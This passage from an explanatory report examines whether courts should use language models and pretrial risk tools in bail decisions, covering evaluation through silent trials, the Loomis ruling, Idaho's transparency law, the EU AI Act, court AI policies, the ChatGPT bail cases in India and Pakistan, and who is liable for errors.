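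The court should first define the exact task. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes work, gives the example of a tool that helps lawyers challenge racial disparities in sentencing. Ordinary software calculates the statistics, a language model explains them, and an attorney reviews every report. The evaluators judge the finished report. Evaluators of a bail tool should likewise test everything the judge would receive, including any summary or score, using the prompt and documents the court would use.

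The court should next test the model's accuracy on past cases from that court, including calibration and error rates by race. Matched pairs of files should vary names, dialect, neighborhood and disability, with enough files to detect the smallest gap the court considers serious. The files should resemble local cases and include every language the court handles. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models and found that racial bias was stronger in English, while gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin. The stability tests should use the same files, and the court should set its pass marks before seeing any results.

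A model that passes can move to a **silent trial**. Staff run it on every new case and save its advice before the hearing, but nobody involved in the case sees that advice. This tests the model with the incomplete files and short deadlines of a real court. Nobody can choose easy cases or tidy the documents, and the outcomes cannot have been in the model's training data.

After the cases end, researchers can compare the advice with what released defendants did. They still will not know how detained people would have behaved, so they will need the same kind of bounds that researchers used in Dane County. The trial also has to be large. Suppose that, among defendants who would stay out of trouble if released, the model recommends detention for 30% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants. Reliably detecting that gap takes about 1,400 such defendants of each race, all of whom judges released.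 A small county might need years to collect that many cases, or might have to run the trial jointly with other counties.

A silent trial cannot show how judges would react to the advice. If the model does well in the silent trial, the court can test their reactions in a randomized trial like Dane County's.

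## What the law allows and who answers for the decision

Some objections to risk tools would remain even if every score were accurate. The law presumes that a person awaiting trial is innocent, yet a court can jail that person partly because of what other people with similar records did.

### Objections to any prediction

*Smart Justice?* (Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann, 2025) compares US bail reforms with several theories of what criminal justice is for. In the traditional view, courts decide whether someone committed a crime and punish it. "Actuarial justice", which criminologists described in the 1990s, manages groups of people according to their statistical risk. "Preventive justice" restricts people to stop future harm. Pretrial risk tools fit the two newer theories much better than the traditional one.

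The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, who developed the theory of preventive justice, accept that a state may sometimes detain dangerous people, but only under strict conditions. According to Wenzelburger and colleagues, Ashworth and Zedner want the court to judge the person as an individual, not simply as a member of a group with a given level of risk. They would also require the state to prove a significant risk of serious harm and to let the person challenge the finding. A PSA score alone can't meet these conditions, because it describes how a group of earlier defendants behaved.

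Ben Green's *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020) argues that a risk score makes jailing people before trial look objective and so protects a practice that reformers should be challenging. In a 2019 statement, 27 academics warned that no adjustment could fix the technical flaws in pretrial risk tools, including their reliance on arrest records. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had published Colorado's first statewide tool, withdrew its support for these tools in 2020.

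The Bail Project, which pays bail for people who can't afford it, asks in *Are Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Setting the Stage for AI Judges?* why a court would trust a tool more than an individualized hearing. It prefers court reminders and help with housing or childcare. It reports that its clients return to over 90% of their court dates with none of their own money at stake. That figure is a share of court dates, not of people, so it can't be compared with the 83% of felony defendants who attended every date in 2009. If each client had three dates and a 90% chance of attending each one, about 73% would attend all three.

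Defenders of the tools reply that bail law requires judges to predict, with or without a tool. When a judge predicts without one, nobody can check the prediction's calibration or see which facts went into it. The individualized hearing may also last only a few minutes. A score can be a reason to release someone, as in the Utah trial.

This is a good reply to anyone who prefers a judge's instinct to a formula. It doesn't address the objection that the state should not jail people based on predictions at all, but that objection applies equally to judges who don't use a tool, and the Supreme Court rejected it in *Salerno*.

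Individual judgment is also more like statistical prediction than it seems. Suppose a judge learns that Daniel, the 22-year-old charged with theft, missed his last hearing because he went to the wrong courthouse. The judge may think Daniel is likely to attend the next one, but only because people who make that mistake usually do. A hearing adds facts that the formula leaves out, and it gives Daniel a chance to answer. A language model could use those facts, but it could not replace his chance to answer.

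Green's concern about legitimacy is harder to settle because official advice made judges in the mid-Atlantic city more willing to jail people, but made judges in Kentucky more willing to release them without money bail. Whether a tool legitimizes detention or release depends largely on the local decision framework.

### What *Loomis* decided

The best-known US ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerned sentencing. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision.

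Loomis argued that using COMPAS to sentence him had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He said that he couldn't test the score because the company kept its weights secret, that his sentence was not individualized because the score reflected group data, and that the score took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, which he could check, and that he could argue that the scores were wrong. It also held that judges could consider a score in an individualized sentence as long as they also weighed other factors, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. Loomis had not made an equal protection claim.

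The answer on secrecy is the weakest. A defendant who can see the inputs can correct a wrong arrest count, but can't find out whether the correction should change the score or whether the formula gives arrests too much weight.

The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, for example that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

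Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That line is hard to draw. If a judge would have set cash bail without the score but orders release after seeing it, the score changed the outcome, even if the judge can truthfully list other reasons. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so the court did not have to address a case in which the score made a difference.

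The justices also had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Abrahamson recalled that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, yet it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, the tool's maker.

### Why *Loomis* settles little about bail

The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and Loomis challenged only the use of risk scores at sentencing. Some of the court's reasoning does not apply to bail. The court restricted the scores partly because a sentence also punishes, and a person's future risk has no bearing on how much punishment they deserve. Bail is not supposed to punish, and the judge has to assess the defendant's risk. A rule against using scores to decide who goes to jail would therefore remove much of a pretrial tool's purpose.

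The objection to secrecy is stronger at bail because the defendant has not been convicted and the defense may have only minutes to respond. The PSA largely avoids this problem because the points it assigns are public.

In the main constitutional challenge to New Jersey's system, *Holland v. Rosen* (2018), a man released to home detention with an ankle monitor claimed a right to have the judge consider cash bail instead. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against him. The court did not decide whether the PSA was accurate enough to justify detention.

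### Idaho's transparency law

EPIC, a privacy group that supports such laws, reports in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) that Idaho was the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial tools. The law, *Pretrial risk assessment tools* in the Idaho Statutes, lets the public inspect all the data and records that a builder used to create or validate a tool. Once a court has considered the tool, a defendant may review every calculation behind their own score. Builders can't use trade secrets to keep the public material out of a court case. The law does not require a tool to be accurate or fair, but it gives outsiders the material they need to check whether it is.

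Court staff can show a defendant the whole PSA calculation on one page. A language model's calculation consists of billions of multiplications, and no single one corresponds to a reason. Most companies do not publish the text used to train their models, and even those that let anyone download a model often keep that text private. Idaho's definition of a pretrial tool would probably cover a language model that estimated risk and recommended bail, and it is hard to see how a leading commercial model could comply. The definition would probably not cover a model that only summarized the file.

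The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) has five questions for judging how much scrutiny a system needs. The answers differ greatly between pretrial risk tools and language models.

| Question | PSA | Language model reading a case file |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff trace each step to the result? | Yes | No |
| Does the same input always give the same output? | Yes | Not guaranteed |
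| Does it use only structured data? | Yes, nine answers | No |
| Can the agency fully test it before use? | The calculation, yes; its local accuracy requires outcomes | No |
| Does its logic stay fixed? | Yes, until the developers revise it | Only if the court freezes the version |

A language model makes some requirements easier to meet. It can use a letter from Daniel's treatment program, which makes its assessment closer to an individual judgment. A court can also save the exact prompt, documents and answer. A defense lawyer with access to the same model could then delete a disputed remark and run the request again, which nobody can do with a judge's reasoning. But the model's stated reasons are a poor substitute for the calculation that Idaho's law requires, because they may not explain its estimate.

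A county could still comply by having a language model write the code for an ordinary formula, then publishing the code, the data and the points.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The Act's preamble ties the ban to the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on their actual behavior.

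The ban probably does not cover most bail decisions. The preamble describes predictions made without human assessment and without reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts, whereas a bail judge sees someone whom police have already arrested on evidence. Predicting a missed court date is also different from predicting a crime. A system that decided detention by scoring people on age and address would come much closer to being banned.

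Systems outside the ban can still count as "high-risk". That category includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Providers of high-risk systems must document them, manage the quality of their data, test their accuracy and design them for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using these systems. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

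These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses like these. A court buying such a system needs to check the amended timetable.

A language model clearly counts as AI under the Act, but lawyers could argue about whether a short point scale does. If the scale doesn't count, the language model, which is more opaque, would face the stricter rules.

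### Drafting, research and deciding

Many judges already use AI for other work. More than 60% of the federal judges who responded to a Northwestern University survey published in March 2026 had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). The true share is uncertain because judges who use AI may have been more likely to respond, or reluctant to admit it.

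Court rules differ in how firmly they separate this work from deciding cases:

- **California.** A rule in force since September 2025 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy must keep confidential information out of public systems and require staff to check output for errors. The rule covers staff and judges' administrative work, while a separate advisory standard covers judges when they decide cases. Neither expressly forbids a judge to consult a model about bail.
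- **England and Wales.** Guidance first issued in 2023 and later revised treats summarizing text and administrative work as potentially useful. It advises judges against using AI for legal analysis, or for research they can't verify.
- **Kerala, India.** The High Court's 2025 policy for district courts forbids using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, which would include a bail order.
- **New York.** Court employees must complete a training course and may use only approved tools, Queens Daily Eagle reports.

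New York's approach is the easiest to enforce, because administrators can check which tools are on a court's computers but not whether a summary changed a judge's mind. The EU partly avoids this problem by also treating research and interpretation for a judge as high-risk, and exempting only minor tasks such as routine administration.

AI companies' terms also restrict such uses. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited using its models to make criminal justice decisions, such as those about parole or sentencing. OpenAI's policies from October 2025 barred automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as law enforcement without human review, and predicting crime solely from profiling. Google's terms required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights. A company can cut off a court that breaks its terms, but a defendant generally can't enforce a contract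 between the two. A county that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't depend on these companies.

### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) is the most detailed US guidance that would apply to a language model in a bail court, but following it is voluntary. A task force led by a former chief justice of Texas wrote it, and its funders include Microsoft.

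An agency begins by screening for unacceptable uses. These include systems that make decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, and systems that impair a person's right to contest a decision. If the agency can't fix the problem, it should not buy the system.

Any tool that influences pretrial release, whether a formula or a language model, then counts as "substantial risk". The agency also rates the likely benefit, using evidence from pilots or independent research. If the benefit is substantial, the agency may proceed with extra safeguards, such as independent validation, a record of every override, and a way for people to challenge decisions. If the benefit is low, the advice is generally to avoid the system.

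On the published evidence, including the Llama 3 test in Dane County, a language model that recommends bail belongs in the second group, though good results in a silent trial could change that rating. Under the framework, agencies should also compare a system with the best alternative, which for many counties may be the PSA.

The task force recognizes that staff may use general-purpose chatbots without any formal purchase. The Council on Criminal Justice advises each agency to write a policy on them. It lists routine letters and legal research among the work a policy might permit. The work it lists to prohibit includes recommendations about an individual's liberty, and summaries of evidence presented as original analysis.

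### ChatGPT in two bail cases

In the clearest documented use of a language model in a bail case, Justice Anoop Chitkara of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court consulted ChatGPT in March 2023 while considering bail for Jaswinder Singh, who was accused of murder and other crimes. The National (2023) reported that the judge used it "to make a decision", while The Japan Times (2023) reported that he refused bail and used ChatGPT to help justify his reasoning.

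According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom*, Chitkara wondered whether he was relying too heavily on his own view that unusual cruelty should count against bail, so he asked ChatGPT to summarize case law on the question. He said he did not rely on it to decide the case. In his order, quoted by Maktoob Media, he wrote that the reference to ChatGPT was not an opinion on the merits and was "only intended to present a broader picture on bail jurisprudence".

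By that account, ChatGPT did legal research and made no prediction about Singh. But the research concerned a principle that counted against him, so a wrong answer could still have affected his liberty. Checking the principle in published judgments would have been safer.

In Pakistan, Judge Mohammad Amir tried ChatGPT on a bail petition from a 13-year-old boy accused of attempted rape. Daily Pakistan describes this as a test. It reports that bail was granted on the facts of the case, because the complaint to police was two days late and the two families had a history of hostility.

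No published report appears to document a US court using a language model's risk estimate to set bail. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a judge's private use of a chatbot might not appear in the court record.

### Who answers for a mistake

In New Jersey, June Rodgers brought a product liability claim against the foundation behind the PSA after her son was killed, allegedly by a man whom a state court had released days earlier. Under such a claim, the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof that it was careless.

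A federal judge dismissed the claim in 2019. The foundation's own *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (Arnold Ventures, 2019) quotes his finding that the PSA "does not supplant judicial decision making but merely informs" the judge. On appeal, the Third Circuit agreed in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) that the PSA is not a "product" under New Jersey law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and a formula that provides information is neither a physical object nor much like one.

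The ruling is not binding precedent, and it might not protect a company that sells a language model, because such a company distributes its system commercially. The company could still argue that a bail recommendation is only information, and the Third Circuit noted that holding people liable for distributing ideas would raise free speech concerns.

US judges are generally immune from damages suits over their judicial decisions, so suing the judge is not a realistic alternative. A person jailed because of a bad score would face the same obstacles as Rodgers.

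Judges could also face discipline. A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order that cites nonexistent statutes or cases. Its sponsor, State Senator Michelle Hinchey, plans to push for it in the 2027 session. The Queens Daily Eagle reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey admitted in 2025 to issuing error-ridden orders containing AI-generated material. The New Jersey judge blamed an intern's unauthorized use of ChatGPT.

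The bill would do little about the errors most likely to matter at bail. A release decision usually turns on facts about the defendant, and a model could invent a missed hearing without citing any law. The Mississippi order contained such an error, with allegations that were not in the original complaint. A jailed defendant's quickest remedy is to ask a court to review the detention. The defense can find the error much more easily if the court keeps and hands over the prompt, the documents and the model's answer.
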